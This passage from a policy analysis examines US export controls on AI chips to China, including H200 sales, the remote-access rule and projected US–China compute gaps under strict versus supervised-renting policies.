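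The H200 policy was a partial test of the alternative. Washington allowed the sales, which Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Beijing then blocked most of the imports to protect demand for domestic chips. China therefore seems likely to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are available. But the controls still give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's products, especially those that would otherwise have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad.

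#### What stricter enforcement could change

ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule extends the US lead in compute by about six months. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If Chinese developers lost a third of the compute they can use for frontier training and the remainder grew 1.9-fold a year, the rate in IFP's projection, they would need about seven and a half months to return to their earlier level. But they would lose the full third only if BIS refused nearly every licence and nobody found a way around the rule.

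*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, compares two policies over a longer period. It measures the gap between the total AI compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms, so its ratios are not comparable with the sixteenfold figure above.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
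|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies under supervision | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12x, instead of 6x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference to the gap in 2027. By 2030, the gap depends at least as much on how many chips China can make, because strict controls with strong Chinese production leave the same fivefold gap as supervised renting with weak production. Rhodium Group thinks a policy between the two is most likely.

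Even doubling the leader's compute advantage from 6x to 12x would add only about two and a half months to the lag between models, because that is how long a leader takes to double its effective compute at the 24-fold yearly growth used above. The lag would grow more if Chinese developers also lost access to American models for distillation.
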